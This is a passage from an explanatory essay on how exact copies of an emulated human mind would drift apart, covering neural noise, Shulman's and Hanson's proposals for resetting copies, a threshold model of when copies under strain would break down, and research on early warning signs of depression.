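Part of the reason may be that a stimulus damps the brain's ongoing rhythms. *The Relationship between Trial-by-Trial Variability and Oscillations of Cortical Population Activity* used magnetic recordings of people repeatedly shown the same image. When the researchers removed alpha and beta rhythms from the data, the fall in variability disappeared. The strength of those rhythms explained 86% of the differences between people in how far variability fell. Two copies might therefore become more alike partly because the rhythms in which they differed had weakened, even if their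 individual neurons did not fire in step.

*Where's the Noise?* describes the same effect in a simulated network with no noise. Variability fell more for stimuli the network had received more often. If brains behave the same way, a familiar voice would bring two copies closer together than a stranger's would.

Shared input does not always reduce variability. *Size tuning of neural response variability in laminar circuits* found that very small images made many neurons in macaque visual cortex more variable than they were before the images appeared. The convergence probably also fades soon after the input ends. In the model of visual cortex in *The Dynamical Regime of Sensory Cortex*, once the stimulus ended, activity returned to its spontaneous level about as fast as a single neuron's voltage decays.

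The copies' own states would still affect how they respond to the same input. Isbister, Reyes-Puerta and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns*, moved single whiskers of anaesthetised rats, typically 200 times, and recorded neurons in several layers of cortex. In many pairs of neurons, the interval between their first spikes stretched or shrank from trial to trial, apparently depending on how excitable the two cells were. If one copy were drowsier than the other, the same touch might produce the same sequence of spikes in both but at a different pace.

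### Five people and a western

In 2004, Uri Hasson and colleagues scanned five people while each watched the same half hour of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. On average, activity in nearly 30% of one viewer's cortical surface was significantly correlated with activity at the same place in another viewer's. The viewers had different memories and could look wherever they liked on the screen. Two copies of one person would presumably match more closely.

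How similarly viewers' brains respond to a film depends heavily on the film. In later work by Hasson's group, an episode of Alfred Hitchcock's television series produced similar responses across viewers in about 65% of the cortex, while an unedited video of a New York park did so in less than 5%. Copies would therefore keep their brain activity more similar by watching the Hitchcock episode together than by sitting together in a park.

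Brain scans of this kind measure blood flow, which changes over several seconds and reflects the activity of many thousands of neurons. Two viewers' scans could therefore match even if their individual neurons fired at unrelated times. The scans also don't show what each viewer will remember.

### Memories that stay separate

The mathematics of convergence assumes that both systems follow the same rule. Copies that have learned different things have different synaptic strengths, so they respond to the same signal by slightly different rules. Suppose shared input multiplies the difference D between two copies' activity by c at each step, but the mismatch between their rules adds m:

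D → cD + m.

The difference then settles at m/(1 − c). If c is 0.5 and m is 0.1, it settles at 0.2 and stays there no matter how long the copies share their input.

*Chaos synchronization* (Laureano, Mendes and Ferreira, 2024) describes generalized synchronization, a weaker form of agreement that systems with different rules can still reach. Each system's state then depends on the other's in a stable way but doesn't equal it. A rough analogy is two people who speak different languages following the same football match on the radio.

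In the earlier example of a woman copied during a video call, only B hears a colleague belittle her work. If both copies watch a film that evening in which a manager mocks an employee, activity in their visual areas may be very similar. But the film reminds only B of the colleague, so the copies form slightly different new memories. If a friend told A what the colleague said, A would remember hearing it from the friend, while B would remember the call.

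### Shulman's fresh copies

An operator could keep two copies alike by correcting their states directly. Laureano and colleagues describe a method that adds to one chaotic system a correction proportional to its difference from another. If the correction acts on every variable and removes differences at a rate k while chaos enlarges them at a rate L, the differences grow at a net rate of L − k, so the systems converge when k exceeds L. With L at 50 per second, the illustrative value used earlier, B's variables would have to move towards A's with a time constant shorter than 20 milliseconds. The operator would have to read A's whole state and adjust B's continually, which would keep B's thoughts from diverging far from A's.

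Restarting both copies from a saved state is simpler. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. After a short period of work, each copy would be replaced by a fresh one from the same saved state.

One of Shulman's reasons is productivity. People work better at some moments than others, depending on fatigue, boredom and distractions. An operator could save an emulation's state regularly and identify the moment when she worked best. The operator could then start a copy from that saved state for each short task and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour.

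Another reason to reset copies is to keep them loyal. An operator could test copies of one saved state exhaustively, for example in staged situations, to learn how they would behave. The results would become less reliable as experience changed a copy's values, so the copies could consent to being deleted before then. Shulman suggests that a government could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy in this way. Rival states could also form joint inspection teams from copies that each side trusted. If the teams were regularly reset, a country could let them inspect its territory without worrying that they would pass on what they had seen. He acknowledges that the same method could support a permanent totalitarian state.

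The scheme requires people who accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Someone who shares this view might regard being deleted and replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. But agreeing in advance is easier than agreeing on the day, because a copy who fell in love that afternoon has a reason to refuse that she did not have in the morning.

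### The price in lost learning

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied that using only brief copies of one central emulation could greatly reduce innovation. Copies assigned to different tasks learn different things, and their minds may be hard to merge afterwards. The copy who is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson also thinks that ordinary contracts and property rights could achieve most of the cooperation that Shulman wants from shared values.

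The simplest drawback of resets is relearning. If a copy needs r days to master the details of a job and is reset every T days, she spends a fraction r/T of her time relearning them. For a job that takes a day to learn, that would be 20% of her time with a reset every five days, and about 3% with a reset every thirty.

Shulman's remedy is to take a new snapshot once a copy has learned what the job requires, and to make further copies from that. Those copies don't have to learn the job again, but some of the stability is lost. If an operator always restarts a team from the same saved state, its members will have the same character in ten years as they have today. If the operator instead saves one member's state each week and restarts the whole team from it, the members never diverge for more than a week, but the team as a whole changes over the years as a single person would. The team also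 keeps only the chosen member's experience. If ten copies each solved a different problem that week, the other nine would have to write down their solutions for the chosen one.

### Spurs and clans

Hanson describes a milder version in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), in which emulations dominate the economy. An emulation with a short task to do creates a "spur", a copy that works for perhaps a few hours and then ends or retires to a much slower speed. The original carries on with her life and loses only what the spur learned but didn't report. A spur sent to find a mistake in a long contract could report it in one sentence, and nobody would need to remember the rest of the contract. Spurs have little time to develop a character of their own, although they have private thoughts and momentary disagreements, as any other copies do.

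Hanson calls all the copies descended from one person a clan. In a passage of the book quoted on Econlib, he expects copies who plan together and then split up to carry out the plan to feel that they are the same person. He thinks copies who openly disagree are more likely to see themselves as different people. To stay united, clans may discourage open disagreement, emphasise their shared mental style and memories of early life, and pay less attention to recent opinions and memories, which often differ.

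A rule against open disagreement would make copies behave more alike but might not make them think more alike. It could even hide divergence, since two copies who stopped discussing whether to leave their employer would not know how far apart their views had moved. Talking about early life seems more likely to work, because the copies share those memories and repeating them would help keep their recollections similar. Bryan Caplan, the economist who quoted the passage, doubts that clans would form at all. He expects people to own emulations and to prefer obedient, "robot-like" ones, which would identify with their owners' interests.

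### A hundred copies of one community

In *Help Me Imagine*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks readers to imagine belonging to a close community of fifty to a few hundred people, such as a cleaning firm whose staff are also one another's friends and spouses. In this scenario, somebody made a hundred exact copies of the community five years ago, with everyone's permission, and spread them around the world. Each copy has slightly different customers and surroundings. Members can ignore the other communities, learn from them, or deliberately stay similar to them.

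Copies could learn a lot from one another. A woman could find out how many copies of her and her husband were still together, and what the others had argued about. These statistics would be more relevant to her than any a marriage counsellor could offer. If 30 of the hundred couples had separated, she could estimate the risk to her own marriage at 30%, with a typical error of about five percentage points, √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100).

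The communities would have to stay similar for the comparison to remain useful. Hanson suggests that they might coordinate changes to how they organise work, who lives with whom, which films they watch and when, and what they eat for dinner. The copies would then share many experiences, which should make their habits and character diverge more slowly. The effect might be modest, because people's lives also depend on customers, illnesses and chance remarks that a schedule can't control. Too much coordination would also be a problem, because if all hundred communities ran in lockstep, a hundred identical marriages would provide no more information than one.

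Comparing notes could also change what people do. In Hanson's example, a man stays late at a party and his wife doesn't mind. She then learns that most of her copies were angry with their husbands for doing the same, and she is tempted to get angry too. If a few copies of a man run away, the wives of all the others may start to worry. Such news could make the communities more similar, but something that happened in three copies of a marriage could also make all hundred worse. Hanson raises these as questions and does not claim to know how much synchronization people would tolerate.

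### How much a reset limits

If copies are reset to the same saved state every T days, no difference between them can be more than T days old. Suppose each copy's character drifts at random, independently of the others, and the variance of the drift grows by s² a day. After t days without a reset, the difference between two copies has a variance of 2s²t. With resets, the variance never exceeds 2s²T. Ten years is about 520 weeks, so after ten years, weekly resets would keep the typical difference in character at least about 23 times smaller (√520) than it would be without them. The 2s²T limit still holds if the copies reset on different days, because no copy is ever more than T days from the saved state.

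Resets do much less to limit faster kinds of divergence. Within a fraction of a second of each restart, copies with private noise would again have nearly unrelated membrane potentials, and they would still disagree about hard questions. A weekly reset would keep two copies of a judge from developing different philosophies of punishment, but they might still give different sentences in a borderline case on the first morning after a reset.

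A reset also returns every copy to the same weaknesses, including any grudge, bad habit or mistaken belief in the saved state and anything that might eventually make her break down. A copy who has been reset can't remember how she overcame a problem last time. Suppose a swindler has a trick that works on a fresh copy 2% of the time. Someone who kept her memories would soon learn to recognise the trick, but to a copy who is reset after each attempt, it is always new. The chance that it works at least once in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

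## How far apart in time copies would break down

Suppose a company runs a hundred copies of one emulated accountant and gives them all more work than they can manage. One breaks down, becoming too exhausted, anxious or depressed to carry on. The others might break down hours, weeks or years later.

If the copies were in lockstep, all hundred would break down at the same step. No data exist for copies with private noise, so their timing has to be estimated with a model. In the model used here, a copy breaks down when its strain reaches a threshold. Strain stands for whatever builds up under pressure, such as worry and lost sleep. Nobody has found a single variable in the brain that plays this role, and the numbers below are illustrations. The model can still help work out which features of the copies' lives would affect the timing most.

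### Strain that rises to a threshold

Statisticians often model the time of an event as a first-passage time, which is when a fluctuating quantity first reaches a threshold. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) reviews such models for durations ranging from hospital stays to marriages. In a 1972 model of strikes, the quantity is the distance between the positions of management and workers, and the strike ends when that distance reaches zero. In medicine, the quantity is usually a patient's health, which doctors cannot observe directly.

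For a copy, let strain start at zero and rise by m a day on average, with private noise of size s added:

x(t) = mt + sW(t).

W(t) is a random walk with a standard deviation of √t after t days. The copy breaks down when x first reaches a. With a steady upward drift, the first-passage time follows a distribution called the inverse Gaussian. *Joint Modeling of Multiple Longitudinal Biomarkers and Survival Outcomes via Threshold Regression* (2025) gives its mean and its shape, which in the notation used here are a/m and a²/s². The variance is the cube of the mean divided by the shape:

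(a/m)³ / (a²/s²) = a s²/m³.

Strain has no natural unit, so the breakdown threshold a can be set to 1. If strain rises by an average of m = 0.01 a day, the copies last 100 days on average. The standard deviation of their breakdown times is 30 days if the noise s is 0.03 per square-root day, and 3 days if s is 0.003. After 100 days, the larger noise has spread the copies' strain by about 0.03 × √100, or 0.3. At 0.01 a day, strain takes 30 days to rise by that much.

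The gap between two copies' breakdowns has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single copy's breakdown time, or about 42 days with the larger noise and 4 with the smaller. In a group of a hundred copies, the first would break down around day 92 and the last around day 108 with the smaller noise, or around days 50 and 190 with the larger.

It is hard to say which value of s is more realistic. At 0.03, strain would drop on about 37% of days, which sounds like a difficult few months for a person. At 0.003, almost every day would be worse than the one before. But some of a person's good days have causes that copies could share, such as weekends or a kind message to the whole team. These affect all the copies together, so they don't separate them. Only variation the copies don't share belongs in s, and for copies with the same job it could be much smaller than one person's mood diary would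 suggest.

Copies could also differ in how fast their strain rises. A copy with slightly easier clients, whose strain rises by 0.009 a day, lasts 111 days on average, while one whose strain rises by 0.011 a day lasts 91. A 10% spread in m therefore produces a spread of about 10 days even without noise. Independent sources of variation combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With the smaller noise, the total is √(3² + 10²), or 10.4 days, and nearly all of it comes from differences in clients. With the larger noise, it is √(30² + 10²), or 31.6 days, so giving every copy identical clients would hardly narrow the window.

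The spread also depends on how much strain she had accumulated when she was copied. If she had used up 90% of her capacity, her copies would last 10 days on average, with a standard deviation of 9.5 days when s is 0.03. They would break down closer together than a rested woman's copies, but the spread would be much larger relative to the time they had left.

### Why the timing can be close when the spikes are not

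The membrane potentials of copies with private noise lose most of their resemblance within tens of milliseconds, but in the model the copies can still break down within days of each other after three months. This is because strain changes slowly, adding up millions of brief differences that mostly cancel.

Suppose the rate at which strain builds up fluctuates around its average with a standard deviation of r, and each fluctuation lasts for a time c. The noise in the total is then about

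s = r√(2c).

If fluctuations last 20 milliseconds and r is 1 a day, a hundred times the average rate, then s is about 0.0007 and the copies' breakdown times have a standard deviation of only 16 hours. If fluctuations last a whole day and r is equal to the average rate, then s is 0.014 and the standard deviation is 14 days. A bad night's sleep can therefore matter more than a much stronger disturbance that lasts a fraction of a second.

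If neural noise makes one copy snap at her husband and she sleeps on the sofa for a week, that is a long fluctuation in the model, or a change in m if the marriage never recovers. Fast noise probably also affects exactly when a copy collapses, since one already close to the threshold might cry at one email and get through the next.

A copy could also break down in several ways. Lee and Whitmore describe models in which a patient has a separate threshold for each cause of death and dies of the cause whose threshold is reached first. If a copy could succumb to either panic or depression, independently of each other, and each took 100 days on average with a standard deviation of 30 days, she would last about 84 days on average. Two copies might break down in the same week with different symptoms.

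### Shocks, steady pressure and bad luck

The model predicts that copies under steady pressure that they all share would break down within days or weeks of each other. A sudden shock that reaches all of them could make them break down together. For example, the hundred accountants might learn on day 50 that their employer plans to delete them, and the news might add 0.6 to everyone's strain. With s at 0.003, their strain is between about 0.45 and 0.55 when they hear, so all of them cross the threshold at once. With s at 0.03, their strain varies much more, so about 68 break down immediately and the rest last roughly another two weeks on average.

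A smaller shock mostly shifts the date when the copies break down. If the news added only 0.2, none of the copies with the smaller noise would break down that day, but all of them would break down around day 80 instead of day 100.

Copies who are under no particular pressure could break down at very different times. *A Dynamical Systems View of Psychiatric Disorders* (2024) proposes that a healthy state has a "basin of attraction", a range of conditions from which a person returns to normal, and that disorders are other stable states in which she can become trapped. Lee and Whitmore list a model that suits the healthy state, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which is a random walk that drifts back to a fixed level. In this model, a healthy person breaks down only if an unusual run of bad luck pushes her out of the basin before she can recover.

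Let c be the time she takes to recover from an ordinary setback and b the distance to the edge of the basin, measured in standard deviations of her usual mood. When b is large, the average wait is approximately

T = c (√(2π)/b) e^(b²/2).

A copy who recovers in about five days lasts roughly a year on average if her breaking point is three standard deviations away, and more than 25 years if it is four. Her chance of breaking down is about the same every day, however long she has been well, so the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. If copies last 1,000 days on average, two of them would break down an average of 1,000 days apart. Among a hundred copies, the first might break down after ten days and the last after 14 years.

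Some copies might never break down. Lee and Whitmore point out that a process drifting away from the threshold may never reach it. Suppose a copy's strain falls by 0.001 a day because she rests slightly more than she needs to. With s at 0.03 and a threshold one unit away, her chance of ever breaking down is e^(−2 × 0.001/0.0009), or about 11%.

Real lives would probably mix these cases. Months of shared overwork might bring the edge of each copy's basin closer without pushing any of them over it. Each copy would still need some bad luck to break down, but the risk would rise for all of them in the same period, so their breakdowns would cluster more than they would by chance.

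### Resets that turn pressure into luck

An operator who restarts the copies from a saved state also restores the strain they had when it was saved. With m at 0.01 and s at 0.03, a copy who starts with zero strain and is reset every 30 days has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of breaking down before each reset. If the operator waits 60 days between resets, the chance is about 5.6%, and the copy would last about 18 rounds on average, or three years.

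Resets also spread the breakdowns out over time. Without them, the hundred copies, all doing the same job, would mostly break down between day 50 and day 190. With a reset every 60 days, each copy has the same chance of breaking down in every round, so the standard deviation of the times to breakdown is about equal to their mean. Five or six copies would break down in the first round, and a few might last more than a decade.

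A saved state with a strain of 0.9 would be a serious problem, because every copy restarted from it would begin about ten days from the threshold.

If the operator restarted the whole team every week from one member's latest state, the copies would inherit that member's strain as well as her memories. With s at 0.03, their strain would typically vary by 0.03 × √7, or about 0.08, by the end of the week, as much as eight days of ordinary pressure would add. When one broke down, most of the others would soon follow.

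The operator could avoid this by always restarting the team from its least strained member, if somebody could measure strain accurately. In a group of a hundred, that copy would be about 0.2 below the average at the end of the week, and a week of work adds only 0.07. The team's strain would therefore fall week after week under a workload that would break any one copy. With s at 0.003, the least strained member is only about 0.02 below average, so the same method would slow the rise in strain but not stop it. It might also select for something other than calm, since a copy who had stopped caring about her clients would look unusually relaxed.

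### Hearing that another copy has broken down

So far the copies have affected each other only through the operator. In practice they would probably also hear about each other's breakdowns, and the news would be alarming. A woman whose colleague has a breakdown can tell herself that he always took things too hard, but she cannot say this about her own copy, who has the same temperament, the same past and perhaps the same workload.

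Suppose each such piece of news adds 0.01 to every other copy's strain, as much as one more day at work. In the group with the smaller noise, about 13 of the hundred copies would ordinarily break down on the peak day. News of one breakdown at that point would push roughly 13 more over the threshold at once, and each of those would add another day of strain for everyone left. The chain reaction could start as early as around day 93, when about one copy a day would ordinarily break down and each breakdown would therefore trigger about one more. Most of the group could then break down within hours, a week before the average copy would have done so alone.

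Copies with the larger noise would be safer as a group, because they would be less similar and few of them would be within one day's strain of the threshold at any given moment.

News of the first breakdown could also prevent others. If the employer responded by halving the workload, most of the remaining copies would still have days to benefit. Someone who wanted the copies to treat the first failure as a warning would have to tell them about it without frightening them, and it might be wiser to announce the shorter hours first.

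### Copies that run at different speeds

According to Lee and Whitmore, a threshold model can measure time by the calendar or by an "operational" measure of how far a disease or wear has progressed. An emulation's strain would depend mainly on how much time she had experienced. If copy A runs at normal speed and copy B runs ten times faster, with the same pressure per experienced day, each might break down after about 100 experienced days. That would be about 100 calendar days for A and ten for B, so B would have to start about 90 days after A for both to fail on the same date.

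Running copies faster also leaves outsiders less time to help. At 100 times normal speed, a standard deviation of 3 experienced days is 43 minutes of real time, and a hundred copies would all break down within about four hours. All of them could break down between a manager's daily checks.

Outside events reach fast and slow copies at different points in their lives. If bad news that adds 0.6 to a copy's strain arrives on the fifth calendar day, A has lived five days, so her strain rises from 0.05 to 0.65 and she copes. B has lived fifty days, so her strain rises from 0.5 to 1.1 and she breaks down. The only difference is that B has worked longer, though an observer might conclude that she was more delicate.

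An employer could use this difference to make a forecast by running one copy ahead at high speed to see when she breaks down. If each copy's time to breakdown has a standard deviation of 3 days, the forecast for the other would be off by about 4 days. However, the fast copy would need colleagues and clients who could keep up with her, and a simulated office might be more or less stressful than the real one. The employer would also have to make the fast copy ill on purpose.

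### Warning signs before depression

The closest human evidence on timing comes from studies of depression, which sometimes develops quite suddenly. Many of these studies assume that it has a tipping point. In this model, unlike the steady-pressure model, strain has a normal level to return to, but the pull towards that level weakens until a small setback can move the person into a different stable state. Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024), in *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*, note that reversing such a shift often takes more effort than preventing it would have.

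If the pull weakens gradually, her recovery from everyday setbacks should slow down first. Researchers call this critical slowing down. Suppose that after each setback her mood returns to normal with a time constant c. Two ratings taken a time d apart then have a correlation, called the autocorrelation, of

e^(−d/c).

With daily ratings, this is 0.37 if c is one day and 0.82 if c is five days. The variance of her mood is proportional to c, so it would be five times as large if c rose from one day to five. A rise in both could warn of a tipping point before her average mood changed.

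In *Critical slowing down as early warning*, Van de Leemput, Wichers and colleagues (2014) looked for these signs in 535 people from the general population and 93 with depression. People who were close to a change in symptoms had higher autocorrelation, higher variance and stronger links between different emotions. The results supported the idea of a tipping point, but the study compared different people over short periods, so it couldn't show that anyone's recovery was slowing.

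Wichers and Groot (2016), in *Critical slowing down as a personalized early warning signal for depression*, followed a 57-year-old man with a history of several depressive episodes as he gradually came off the antidepressant venlafaxine. He did not know when the dose would start to fall. He rated his feelings up to ten times a day for 239 days, giving 1,474 sets of ratings. Around day 127 his depressive symptoms suddenly got worse. Autocorrelation and variance had both risen before the shift, and the links between his feelings had become stronger and more numerous.

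Wichers, Smit and Snippe (2020), in *Early Warning Signals Based on Momentary Affect Dynamics can Expose Nearby Transitions*, repeated the experiment with six people who were reducing or had recently stopped their antidepressants. One person's symptoms increased suddenly on day 119. The autocorrelation in that person's ratings of "feeling down" had started to rise around day 80. The researchers had asked the participant to report when a relapse seemed to be approaching, but the participant did so only on day 119.

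That participant was also taking venlafaxine, and both people's shifts came about a month after their last dose. This is roughly what the model predicts when people share a disturbance and their strain then builds up. But this compares two people researchers singled out because they relapsed, and the other five in the second experiment had no sudden shift during the study. Copies who stopped the same drug on the same day would have far more in common than these two patients, though nobody can say how much closer together they would relapse.

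Larger studies of the warning signs have been less encouraging. *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal* tracked 37 formerly depressed people who were stopping their medication, with five ratings a day for four months. Warning signals appeared before 32.9% of recurrences, averaged across several methods of analysis. People who relapsed had clearer rises in variance than those who stayed well, but not in autocorrelation. In *Risk Ahead*, which used movement sensors instead of ratings, half of the 16 people whose depression returned showed at least one signal. *Predicting recurrence of depression using cardiac complexity* found little evidence of a warning in the intervals between heartbeats.

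*Early warning signals and critical transitions in psychopathology* had described the evidence for personalised predictions as "mounting". Helmich and colleagues now see little support for using early warning signals in clinical psychology. They cite one study of 22 people with recurrent depression that found no such signals, and add that a useful method must predict both whether and when someone will change.

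Missing warning signals don't rule out the threshold model, because strain that simply accumulates would not slow anyone's recovery. It could also be that many episodes follow a sudden shock or bad luck, either of which can come without warning. The difference matters because copies would tend to break down together after a shared shock, but years apart if the timing depended on luck. Mood ratings may also be too crude to detect slowing. The studies cannot separate these explanations, and none measured the same person's breakdown twice from the same starting point.

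Copies would make it easier to find warning signs. Wichers and colleagues needed the previous 30 days of ratings to estimate one person's variance on a given day, and the variance might have changed over that time. An employer with a hundred copies in similar circumstances could ask them all on one afternoon how they felt and measure how much their answers varied. Its estimate of the variance would typically be within about 14% of the true value. If recovery was slowing in all the copies as they approached the same tipping point, their answers would spread further apart and would vary most shortly before the copies all broke down.
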